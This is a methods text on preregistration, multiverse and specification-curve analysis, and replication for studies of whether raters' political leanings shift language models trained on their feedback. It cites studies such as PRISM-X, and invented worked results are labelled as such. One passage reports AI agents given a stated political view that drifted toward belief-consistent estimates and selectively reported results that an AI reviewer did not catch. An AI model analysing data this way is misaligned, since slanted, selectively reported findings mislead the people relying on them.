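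| Training | 15 randomly formed panels of 80 raters per side, with one DPO run per panel, all from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and with the same settings |
| Seeds | One per panel, listed in the plan. If a run crashes, she uses the next seed on a reserve list |
| Checkpoint | The last one, after a single pass through the panel's pairs |
| Primary instrument | Open-ended answers to 1,000 everyday political requests, scored −1 (left), 0 (neutral or refused) or 1 (right) by a fixed classifier that has no information about the panel |
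| Statistical model | A t-test comparing the average scores of the 15 conservative-trained and 15 liberal-trained models |
| Smallest effect of interest | A gap of 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | No test until all 30 models are finished, and no further models afterwards |

Each panel judges the same 4,000 pairs of responses, with one rater per pair, so the topics can't differ between panels. Before recruiting, she checks that in at least half the pairs, the two responses take different political positions.

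The statistical model is deliberately simple. Everything that varies between training runs, including the seed and the people on the panel, shows up as variation among the 15 averages on each side. The test treats the 1,000 requests as fixed, so its conclusion covers only those requests. She lists three secondary analyses, none of which can confirm the prediction if the main test fails: a mixed-effects model that lets the gap vary by request, a questionnaire, and a grouping by party.

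The smallest effect of interest is the smallest gap the researcher would consider worth knowing about. A gap of 0.05 means that five more answers in every hundred move one step to the right, from left to neutral or from neutral to right. She has to justify this figure by what would matter to users, rather than by what her budget allows her to detect.

The number of panels follows from it. Suppose a pilot with other raters suggests that models trained on the same side's feedback differ with a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error of the gap is then

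SE = √(2 × 0.04² / 15) ≈ 0.0146

If the true gap is 0.05, she has roughly a 90% chance of a significant result. But ten pilot models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.073. At the upper end, 15 panels per side would be too few.

The stopping rule matters because training takes weeks and researchers are strongly tempted to check the results early. If a researcher tested after 5, 10 and 15 panels per side and stopped at the first significant result, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 11%. Researchers who want to test early can plan for it by setting stricter significance thresholds.

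She also has to say what would count as no effect. She will conclude that there is no effect worth caring about only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a gap of 0.05 or more to the right and the other ruling out the same gap to the left. If the true gap is zero, she again has about a 90% chance of reaching that conclusion. A non-significant result isn't enough, because with two panels per side the 95% interval would extend 0.17 in each direction, and such a result would be compatible with a very large effect.

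| Observed gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 0.030 to 0.090 | 0.035 to 0.085 | Supports the prediction |
| 0.028 | −0.002 to 0.058 | 0.003 to 0.053 | Inconclusive |
| 0.005 | −0.025 to 0.035 | −0.020 to 0.030 | No effect large enough to matter |
| −0.050 | −0.080 to −0.020 | −0.075 to −0.025 | A real gap, but against the prediction |

An unregistered study is most likely to go wrong in the situation in the second row. The result there narrowly misses significance, and excluding a few more raters or training for one more pass might well make it significant.

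### Which rater studies were preregistered

There seems to be no preregistered study that compares models trained on different groups' feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali and colleagues, reports the closest experiment, but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions preregistration.

Ali and colleagues chose their comparisons based on the ratings, and they made other decisions whose timing a preregistered plan would have recorded. They merged "conservative" (98 people) with "rather conservative" (110) to get a large enough group. After collecting the data, they removed participants who gave a response the same score on all five qualities, but they don't report how many. They also used DPO for the group comparisons because it had produced larger changes than an alternative algorithm in another of their experiments.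 They disclose all of these decisions, and each is defensible, but readers can't tell whether they would have made the same ones if the results had looked different.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's raters in September 2025 to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM feedback, and another was also adapted to the individual rater. A third received a description of the rater in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model. The main text mentions no preregistration. The study tests whether people prefer a model trained on their own ratings, so even with a registered plan it wouldn't settle whether conservatives' feedback changes a model.

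It does show why naming one primary outcome matters. The team compared the personalised model with the pooled one on several measures:

- Raters chose its first response in 31.8% of trials, against 28.5% for the pooled model, which fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).
- After a full conversation, they were not significantly more likely to rank it first (p = 0.31).
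- They rated it 1.46 points higher out of 100, which was significant (p = 0.035).
- They would pay 10 cents more a week for it, which again fell just short (p = 0.052).

An author could claim a benefit from personalisation by reporting only the ratings, or deny one by reporting only the rankings. Kirk and colleagues report all four results and fairly call the gain marginal.

PRISM-X also had a problem that few plans would foresee. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, most often with the pooled model. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by 55 points, while a later one lowered it by about 8. After seeing this pattern, the team decided to adjust for first-turn and later errors separately. That was sensible, and they checked that other ways of handling the errors gave similar results. A plan can prepare for such surprises by requiring researchers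 to decide how to handle them while the models' names are hidden.

The 2025 survey in which 10,007 Americans judged models' slant is an even weaker candidate for a preregistered study of rater effects. Its participants judged finished models and didn't supply any training data. Its abstract also doesn't mention a registration, though the study may still have been preregistered.

### Two preregistered studies of political behaviour

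Two studies of political behaviour in language models show that research on these models can be preregistered. Neither study varies who trained the model, so they provide no evidence for or against a rater effect.

*Framing the Narrative* reports a study, preregistered on OSF, of whether a model's political answers shift towards the views that a user's message implies. The study covered ten subjects, such as immigration and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others rested on left-wing or right-wing premises, and in a third condition the user supplied a short biography.

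The plan contained four predictions, one for each kind of signal and one about answer formats. It also included the null hypothesis that safety training would leave little variation. Changing the terms moved all ten models' answers in the predicted direction, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the premises moved them by 1.14 points.

The fourth prediction failed. The team had expected stronger effects when models wrote freely than when they chose from fixed options. Loaded terms had stronger effects with fixed options in nine of the ten models, while premises had stronger effects in free text in eight. Without the registration, the team could easily have claimed to have expected this mixed pattern, or left it out.

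The biography prediction did only a little better. Race, gender, age and education barely mattered, but stating that the user was liberal or conservative produced gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points. This finding is convincing because it is large and appears in every model analysed, but it deserves less credit as a prediction than the result for loaded terms because the original sample calculation didn't list ideology among the attributes.

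An appendix documents how the study departed from its plan.

| | Registered | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 with open weights | 7 with open weights in the main analysis, 3 closed ones, and 2 older ones kept for a side comparison |
| Biographies | About 350 | 2,700 |
| Terminology prediction | Meaning stays constant when the terms change | Loaded terms may carry different assumptions, so the team narrowed its claim |

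By the time the team collected its data, newer versions had replaced most of the six registered models, and only Falcon 3 entered the main analysis as planned. The plan had allowed for models released after registration. Such a clause could let researchers add models until the results look good, but here the additions worked against the hypothesis. Loaded terms moved the three closed models by about 0.41 points on average and the open ones by 0.88.

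The plan left other gaps. It specified t-tests, which don't account for similarities between questions on the same subject in different countries. When the team added a check that did, 2 of the 40 effects of terms and premises were no longer significant. The rules on refusals covered individual answers but apparently not when to drop a whole model. The team left Gemini out of the biography analysis because only 59% of its answers were usable, and its failures to answer were more frequent when the user was conservative. Readers can't yet compare the appendix with the registration, because the team is withholding the link until a journal or conference accepts the paper.

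The second study tests whether models change people's minds. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Models told to argue for one side shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than models without such instructions, which conversed naturally and had no detectable effect.

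That null result is informative because the team had registered a smallest effect of interest, and the confidence interval for natural conversations excluded it. They can therefore say that any effect is smaller than the one they had decided would matter. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could have placed it just outside the interval.

Aldahoul and colleagues also expected the effect to depend on people's news consumption, political interest and familiarity with language models, but found no such differences. People seemed to move less when the model argued against their own party, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Because they had preregistered that expectation, they couldn't present the result as one they had predicted.

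### Difficulties and replies

Many researchers work with public datasets, which they may have explored before writing a plan. Someone who has spent a month with PRISM can't write her plan as if she hadn't seen the data. She can divide the raters at random, develop her rule for inferring their politics on one half and train the models on the other. But readers have to trust that she never looked at the second half, and she may already have learned what it contains from other papers.

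Collecting new data avoids the problem but costs money. PRISM-X paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes. At that rate and session length, the 2,400 raters in the worked plan would cost about £25,000, before the recruitment platform's fees. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total for much shorter sessions.

Another difficulty is that companies withdraw and update models faster than journals review papers. A question about raters doesn't require the newest model, so the researcher can use one with open weights, archive the exact files and name them in the plan. The scorer is more likely to be changed or withdrawn, particularly if it is a commercial model such as the GPT-4o-mini that Ali and colleagues used. She should save every response so that others can score it again. If she has to allow for a model becoming unavailable, the plan should name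 its replacement.

Vagueness is the most serious weakness in a preregistration. "We will compare the political slant of models trained on liberal and conservative feedback" doesn't determine which analysis to run, because all 36 specifications satisfy it. Researchers can check a plan by giving it to a colleague with a set of invented results. If the colleague's code gives a different answer from theirs, the plan still leaves a choice open. Even a precise plan constrains researchers only if readers can see departures from it. For example, the two researchers who trained models for four countries didn't use the outcome dataset they had originally planned. A change like that may be harmless, but readers need to know when it happened and why.

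A precise plan also commits the researcher to one specification when others may be just as reasonable, so some researchers register a specification curve alongside the main test.

Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration can't make up for weak theory, and that writing a prediction down first doesn't make it better supported. They are right that a plan doesn't make a hypothesis sensible. But a plan also fixes in advance choices that theory rarely settles in research on raters, such as whether to drop the moderates or train for three passes.

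Preregistration allows exploratory analyses, but others worry that it discourages them. Reviewers sometimes treat unplanned analyses as suspect, and a researcher who has promised one test may not look further, which would be a loss in a young field. The researcher who noticed the effect of conservative women's feedback on immigration should report it, say how many subgroups and topics she examined, and make it the main prediction of her next preregistration.

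## Running every defensible analysis: multiverse and specification-curve methods

Preregistration stops a researcher from choosing her specification after seeing the results, but it doesn't show what results the other defensible specifications would have produced. If she preregisters a comparison of liberal and conservative raters that leaves out moderates, and she finds a gap, readers can't tell whether the gap would have remained if she had counted moderates as liberals. A multiverse analysis can show this because it runs the comparison both ways.

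### From a list of choices to a curve

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on two studies of whether fertility affects women's religiosity and politics. The original team had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days than on other days, while women in relationships were more religious. In the first study, of 275 women, the effect of fertility on religiosity differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.012).

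Steegen et al. began by listing the options for turning the raw answers into a data set: five ways to define fertile days, two ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to decide who was single, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, they took these options from the original team's publications, which makes them harder to dismiss as unreasonable.

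These options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but some are inconsistent. For example, a researcher shouldn't judge whether a woman's cycle is regular from the length she reported and then predict her next period from a different length. Removing such combinations left 120. Steegen et al. ran the original analysis on all 120 data sets, and 7 gave a significant result. If fertility had no effect, we would expect about 6.

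Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson had already proposed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015; journal version 2020), which also varies the statistical model and the control variables. They include a specification if it tests the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another one. The researcher estimates them all and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A column of marks below each estimate shows which options produced it. If there are too many specifications to run, she can run a random sample of them.

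*Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that generates the combinations of analysis choices. Researchers write the shared part of the analysis once, mark the places where it can vary and state which combinations are impossible. The tool also lets them remove models that fit the data badly, which they may only discover after running everything. They should not change the set once they start drawing conclusions.

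### A rater effect in 360 specifications

Suppose the researcher with 1,000 raters on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right) lists four groupings, three exclusion rules, five outcomes, three checkpoints and two statistical models. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 360 specifications. She puts every outcome on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and subtracts the left-trained models' average from the right-trained models' average. The table shows invented results, averaged over all the specifications that use each option.

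| Choice | Option | Specifications | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Leave out raters at 4 | 90 | 0.030 |
| | Count them as left | 90 | 0.024 |
| | Count them as right | 90 | 0.022 |
| | Compare only 1–2 with 6–7 | 90 | 0.044 |
| Exclusions | Keep everyone | 120 | 0.029 |
| | Drop people who failed an attention check | 120 | 0.030 |
| | Also drop the fastest 5% | 120 | 0.031 |
| Outcome | Political Compass | 72 | 0.060 |
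| | Similarity to survey answers | 72 | 0.035 |
| | Votes on proposals | 72 | 0.005 |
| | Open-ended text, with a program as scorer | 72 | 0.026 |
| | Open-ended text, with people as scorers | 72 | 0.024 |
| Checkpoint | After one pass | 120 | 0.018 |
| | After three passes | 120 | 0.040 |
| | Best at predicting held-out choices | 120 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model | t-test on the average of each training run | 180 | 0.030 |
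| | Mixed-effects model | 180 | 0.030 |

Both statistical models treat each training run, rather than each answer, as an independent observation. A test that treated each answer as independent would be pseudo-replication, so it doesn't belong on the list of defensible analyses, no matter how many published papers use it.

To see which choices move the estimate, she compares the average gap across the options for each choice. Changing the outcome moves the average gap by up to 0.055, changing the grouping or the checkpoint by up to 0.022, and changing the exclusion rule by 0.002. The statistical model affects the standard errors but not the estimates. If the choices don't interact, the outcome accounts for 67% of the variation among the 360 estimates, the checkpoint for 17% and the grouping for 15%.

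The estimates then run from −0.016 to 0.085, with a median of 0.028. All the negative estimates come from the votes on proposals. On the plot, the marks for those votes would cluster at the low end and those for the Political Compass at the high end, while the marks for the three exclusion rules would be spread almost evenly.

Averages can hide interactions, though. Suppose the gap is 0.12 when she compares only the ends of the scale after three passes, and zero in every other specification. The average would be 0.04 for that grouping and 0.03 for that checkpoint, so each would seem to have a modest influence. A table of every grouping against every checkpoint would show that the whole effect comes from one combination.

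### Testing the whole set

More than 90% of the 360 estimates in the example are positive, but the estimates aren't independent. They come from the same raters, and many share the same trained models, so a chance difference between the two groups could make most of them positive.

Simonsohn and colleagues deal with this by comparing the real curve with curves from data in which the effect can't exist. They shuffle the variable of interest at random, run every specification on the shuffled data, and repeat the process many times. They summarise each curve with one of three statistics:

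- the median estimate
- the share of estimates with the more common sign
- the share of estimates that have that sign and are also significant

The p-value is the proportion of shuffled data sets whose statistic is at least as extreme as that of the real data. The shuffled data go through the same overlapping specifications as the real data, so the comparison accounts for the overlap.

They applied the test to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and to two claims from an experiment in which researchers sent employers job applications with invented CVs and randomly assigned names. Each test used 500 shuffles.

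| | Feminine hurricane names and deaths | Distinctively Black names and callbacks | Distinctively Black names and the benefit of a better CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,728 | 90 | 90 |
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.46) | 3.1 points fewer callbacks (p < 0.002) | 2.0 points less benefit (p = 0.03) |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 (p = 0.16) | 90 (p = 0.13) | 79 (p = 0.13) |
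| Significant estimates with that sign | 37 (p = 0.85) | 85 (p < 0.002) | 13 (p = 0.16) |

Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates have the predicted sign, yet the test provides no evidence for the effect. In the second column, all 90 estimates have the same sign, but the sign test is still not significant. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half, so this p-value means that about a quarter of the shuffled data sets also produced 90 estimates with the same sign. In that case, the evidence comes from the size and significance of the estimates.

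A researcher should choose the statistic in advance because, given the results in the third column, she could report the median and claim an effect, or report either of the other two statistics and claim none. In the rater example, suppose 40 of 500 shuffled data sets give a median at least as far from zero as 0.028. The p-value is then 0.08, so the 360 specifications together don't establish a rater effect.

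### Shuffling raters rather than ratings

Each rater has one political position, so the researcher has to shuffle positions between raters and keep each rater's ratings together. If she shuffled positions between individual ratings, every shuffled group would contain some of everybody's feedback. Harsh and generous raters would then balance out almost perfectly, and the shuffled groups would look far more alike than two groups of different people would.

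The error can be large. With PRISM's 49 or so ratings per person and the intraclass correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the gaps between shuffled groups would be too small by a factor of about 3.3. A comparison of average ratings would then give a significant result about 55% of the time when no difference exists. The same problem applies to trained models, because two models that each learned from a random half of everyone's pairs should differ less than two that learned from separate people.

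She should shuffle the original 1-to-7 positions before forming groups, then apply all four groupings to the shuffled positions. This keeps the specifications as closely related as they are in the real data. Attention checks and completion times stay with the person who produced them.

Shuffling raters also keeps the joint test valid even when the p-values from individual specifications are too small. A t-test on five training runs that share the same raters gives p-values that are too small because it ignores the variation between samples of raters. The joint test accounts for this variation because each shuffled data set puts different people in each group.

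Shuffling assumes that, if there were no effect, any rater could equally well have held any position. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend it for randomly assigned variables, such as the names on the CVs, and suggest bootstrap methods for others. But researchers sometimes shuffle characteristics that nobody assigned, such as birth order. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a study of birth order and willingness to return favours in which about 10% of specifications were significant. The team shuffled birth-order positions between people 500 times to see whether 10% was more than chance would produce.

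Shuffling raters' political positions tests whether position is related to the feedback at all, but not whether politics is the reason. If conservatives are older than liberals, shuffling also breaks the link between position and age, so an age effect on feedback could make the result significant. Shuffling positions only among people of similar age would prevent that.

### The cost of retraining

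Some choices cost little because the researcher makes them after training. She can test a finished model with several instruments, and she can save all three checkpoints during one run. The five outcomes, three checkpoints and two statistical models give 30 analyses of each set of trained models. (Paying people to score open-ended text is the expensive exception.) A new grouping or exclusion rule changes the training data, so it requires new models:

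4 groupings × 3 exclusion rules × 2 groups × 5 seeds = 120 training runs

Changing β or the starting checkpoint would also require new models, and trying two options for either would double the total number of runs. But some groupings share a group. The people at 5 to 7 form the right-wing group both when she leaves out the moderates and when she counts them as left. If every group supplies the same number of preference pairs, she can reuse the models trained on shared groups and needs only 90 runs.

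The joint test takes far more computation. Each shuffled data set needs its own 120 runs, so 500 shuffles need 60,000. At one hour per run, a single processor would take almost seven years.

She can use fewer shuffles and seeds. As with the random groups, 19 shuffles are just enough to reach the 5% level. With one seed per group, each data set needs 24 runs, so the real data set and the 19 shuffled ones need 480. But this test is less likely to detect a real effect, and with a single run per group she can't tell whether an individual specification is significant, so she would have to use the median or the share of signs.

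Small models reduce the cost of each run, though they may respond to feedback differently from large ones, and some can't answer a questionnaire properly. A researcher could run the full multiverse on a small model and then repeat the training on a large model for a few specifications, such as those that gave the lowest, middle and highest estimates.

Another option is to study reward models instead, using fixed features. A language model processes each response once, and the researcher stores the resulting list of numbers, x. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, w · x, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

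P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (x_A − x_B)))

This is an ordinary logistic regression. With a standard penalty on large weights it has only one solution, so she doesn't need several seeds. Each data set needs 24 fits, so 500 shuffles need 12,000, which would take less than seven hours at two seconds each. She can then compare the rewards for left-wing and right-wing statements.

She can even estimate how a language model trained with such a reward would behave. She samples responses from the starting model and scores the slant s of each one once. Under the earlier formula for the ideal result of training, the expected slant is approximately

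Σ s × exp(β × reward) / Σ exp(β × reward)

As in that formula, β is the weight on the reward, so a larger β moves the model further from its starting point. Many training programs use β for the inverse of this weight. Real training only approximates the ideal result, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few responses dominate the sums. The estimate still takes little compute, so researchers can use it to find the specifications that are worth a full training run.

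Finally, she can run only some of the specifications. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, tested three sampling methods and found that, on average, 20% of a multiverse was enough to estimate accurately how much each choice matters. In the rater example that would be 72 specifications. But choosing 72 at random would save almost no training, because the sample would almost certainly include all 12 combinations of grouping and exclusion rule, each of which appears in 30 specifications. She should sample the training choices instead. Four combinations that cover every grouping and every exclusion rule need 40 runs and provide 120 specifications.

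### What related applications show

Searches found no published specification curve of a rater effect on ratings, reward models or trained models. Ali and colleagues varied some of their choices, but only one at a time. In the example above, varying one choice at a time would cover 13 of the 360 specifications, namely the starting one and the 12 that differ from it in a single choice. It could miss an effect that depends on two choices together.

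The closest studies vary how researchers measure a model's politics, not who rated its responses. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses with varied prompts and found that measures of bias were often unstable. Kamal and colleagues found that prompt phrasing affected Political Compass scores, but the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words had little influence. A multiverse analysis of rater effects could therefore leave out the randomness settings but should include prompt phrasing.

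Three applications from 2026 use multiverse methods on other questions. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three published studies. The largest reanalysis concerned German politicians' language. The original researchers had used a language model to classify sentences, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties expressed more communion, or warmth towards others. Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis with 960 combinations of classifier, training data, sentence sample and statistical test.

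Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but the results depended on both the classifier and the sample. When the team took 300 sentences from each party, most of the intervals included zero. They may be wide because that sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original.

The reanalysis also found that one language model, Teuken, gave no usable answer for more than half of the sentences, and that it failed more often for some parties than for others. A normal paper would probably leave this out. A study of raters has the same problem if its scorer fails more often on one group's model. The researcher should report such failures alongside the curve, because silently dropping them would change which specifications readers see.

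Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how an analyst's beliefs affect the search through specifications. They gave AI agents survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some agents were briefly told that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one to report.

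The two sets of agents obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. Their final estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Even when the team scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports on this and three other questions, so reading a finished report rarely reveals this kind of selection.

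The team then pooled the specifications that agents had tried, including some from agents with no stated view, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The measure of immigration mattered most. Using the number of immigrants living in a country made a positive estimate much less likely (odds ratio 0.11), while using the number of new arrivals made one more likely (odds ratio 5.3). Agents who favoured immigration chose the new-arrivals measure more often.

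Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported result is among the specifications:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications at or below the result, share at or above it)

If researchers reported typical specifications, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human analyses, 13.5% did, which the team considers consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents explored too narrow a range.

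Separate evidence supports that concern. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents a financial data set and questions similar to those human teams had tested in an earlier project. None of the agents used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen.

Gao and Xiao then tested ten published papers from a leading management journal. One AI agent listed the possible choices for each paper, and a second rejected the invalid ones and chose the significance test before any estimates existed. Other agents ran the analyses and checked the code. The team reproduced all ten original results and then estimated 1,755 specifications, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

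The direction of a finding usually held up better than its significance. In one paper, all 216 estimates were positive, but only 30% were significant and the typical effect was about half the published size. In another, 95% of the estimates had the published sign but only 3% were significant. The original researchers had clustered their standard errors at too fine a level, a mistake similar to shuffling ratings instead of raters. Clustering at the level at which the treatment varied raised the p-value for their own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15.

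These ten papers show that a finding can depend on a choice its authors barely discuss. Five contained an explicit claim of robustness that the paper's own data didn't support. The ten aren't a random sample of research, and none concerns raters.

### Which specifications belong together

One objection is that a multiverse may combine answers to different questions. The number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving each year could affect support for welfare in different ways, so estimates with opposite signs don't necessarily contradict each other. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, results may differ because the specifications answer different questions.

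Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, separate arbitrary choices from those where one option is better justified. Only equivalent options belong in the same multiverse. If one option is better, the researcher should drop the worse one, and if she can't tell which is better, she should analyse the options separately. Whether options are equivalent is often hard to judge because such choices rarely rest on strong theory, as Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious*.

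This objection applies to the 360 specifications. A questionnaire, a vote and open-ended text may measure different properties of a model, so each needs its own curve. The two ways of scoring open-ended text can share a curve, which leaves 144 specifications. The grouping that compares only the ends of the scale addresses a different question, about people with stronger views, and removing it leaves 108. In the invented results, the average gap falls from 0.030 to 0.020. The smaller number is a clearer measure of how differently models write when they learn from left-wing and right-wing raters.

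A multiverse can also contain more poor specifications than good ones. Linde and colleagues cite a dispute over a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations, most of which a critic considered inferior. Their own reanalysis of children's friendships has a milder version of the problem. Only 47 of 324 intervals supported the claim that children with similar levels of helpfulness are more likely to be friends. But the statistical models worked for as few as 3 classrooms in some specifications and as many as 12 in others, and the intervals included zero more often when there were fewer classrooms, so part of the result's apparent fragility comes from missing data.

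Adding weak specifications makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't make the joint test produce more false positives, because the shuffled data go through the same specifications. Adding near-duplicates makes the curve look more thorough than it is. For example, ten more cutoffs for excluding fast raters would give the researcher 1,560 specifications instead of 360, even though exclusions barely affect the result.

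A multiverse can't expose a flaw that all its specifications share. In one of Gao and Xiao's papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened. A reader who looked only at the share of significant results would have missed this.

All 360 specifications in the rater example likewise use the same people and prompts. If conservatives and liberals wrote prompts about different subjects, that difference could produce a gap in every specification. The joint test might also be significant, because shuffling political positions breaks their link to subject matter as well as to taste.

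Deciding which options to include in a multiverse analysis is also a judgment, and it can change the result. When Gao and Xiao repeated their whole procedure with another company's AI model, the two versions agreed on the validity of 66% of the options both had listed and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, 10% of specifications supported the conclusion in the first version and 46% in the second, because the second model never proposed a control for existing trends.

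Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists of defensible analyses, but argue that selecting a whole family of analyses to get a desired result is harder to hide than selecting one. A specification curve can also settle a dispute without agreement on every choice. For example, critics of the hurricane study objected to how it treated extreme storms and property damage. Even with the original treatment of both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

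A researcher can reduce her influence over the list of analysis options by preregistering it, along with her reasons for leaving options out. Linde and colleagues recommend a registered report, so that independent experts can add or reject options before anyone sees the results. For a study of raters, the experts should include someone who expects a rater effect and someone who doesn't, since each is likely to notice options the other would miss.

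## Repeating a study with the same raters, new raters or new models

A multiverse analysis reuses the same data, so it can't show whether a result depends on which raters took part or which model was trained on their ratings. To find out, researchers have to repeat part of the study. They use "replication" for several kinds of repetition, which test different things.

| What the researcher repeats | What she keeps | What she can learn |
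|---|---|---|
| The analysis | All the data | Whether the published numbers follow from the data |
| The ratings, with the same people later | Raters and items | Whether people's ratings are stable |
| The ratings, with new people from the same groups | Items and instructions | Whether the gap belongs to the groups or to the people sampled |
| The ratings, with new prompts and responses | Groups and instructions | Whether the gap extends beyond the original items |
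| The training, with a new base model | Preference data | Whether the effect depends on the starting model |

Suppose a researcher reports that conservatives' feedback made a model lean 0.05 further right than liberals' feedback did. If a colleague reruns her code and also gets 0.05, he has ruled out a calculation error but not an unusual sample of raters. If he trains a different base model on the same preference pairs and finds a similar gap, the same few conservatives could still be responsible for both results. New raters would address that problem, but if they judge the same prompts about gender, the researchers can't tell whether the gap extends to taxation.

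A failed repeat can also have several explanations. The gap may disappear with a new base model that already leans far left, even though the original finding is still true of the original model. If the colleague changes the raters, the prompts and the base model together and finds no gap, he can't tell which change mattered. If he changes all three and still finds the gap, he has much better evidence that the gap is general.

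### Comparing two estimates

Suppose the colleague recruits new raters and finds a smaller gap.

| | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Repeat | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.13 |

The original result is significant and the repeat is not, so he might report that the finding failed to replicate. But he hasn't tested whether the two results differ. The difference between them is 0.020, and its standard error is

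√(0.020² + 0.020²) ≈ 0.028

The difference is 0.7 standard errors (p = 0.48), so the results are compatible. Averaging them gives a gap of 0.040 with a standard error of 0.014 (p = 0.005), which is stronger evidence than the original study provided. The average may still be too high if the original team published its result only because it was significant.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned about this error in 2006. Researchers also make it within a single study, for example when they find a significant gap among Americans but not among Britons and conclude that the countries differ. They can also make the opposite error and conclude that two gaps are the same because both are significant. Gaps of 0.100 and 0.040, with standard errors of 0.020 and 0.015, are both significant, but the difference between them is 2.4 times its standard error.

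Even if the true gap were exactly 0.050, a repeat with the same sample size would give a significant result only about 71% of the time. The repeat therefore needs a larger sample than the original for a nonsignificant result to be informative.

The calculation also assumes that the two estimates are independent. If the same people took part both times, their habits affect both results. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.020 and the standard error of the average rises to 0.017. Using the same raters again therefore makes change over time easier to detect, but it adds less evidence about the groups they came from than recruiting new raters would.

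### How stable one person's ratings are

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, so researchers can't calculate this figure for them.

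Rater inconsistency makes a gap between groups harder to detect, but it doesn't create one unless it affects the groups differently. Reassuringly, demographics and ideology explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency in a separate dataset of harm ratings.

Removing inconsistent raters is riskier. In the harm data, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so dropping the others would change the result. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will always look consistent.

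The choice of items to repeat can also mislead. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time, including many on which they had strongly disagreed. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. Some of the improvement in their agreement is regression to the mean. Extreme disagreements are partly due to chance, so they tend to shrink when people score again. If a researcher re-collected ratings only for the prompts with the largest political gaps, those gaps would probably shrink too, even if nobody had changed their mind.

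### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

In PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people, born in 52 countries, about 22 months after they had rated responses for PRISM. Each person held four sets of conversations. Three sets were of the kinds used in PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each set, they compared four models blind and side by side.

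| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's feedback and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's feedback | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

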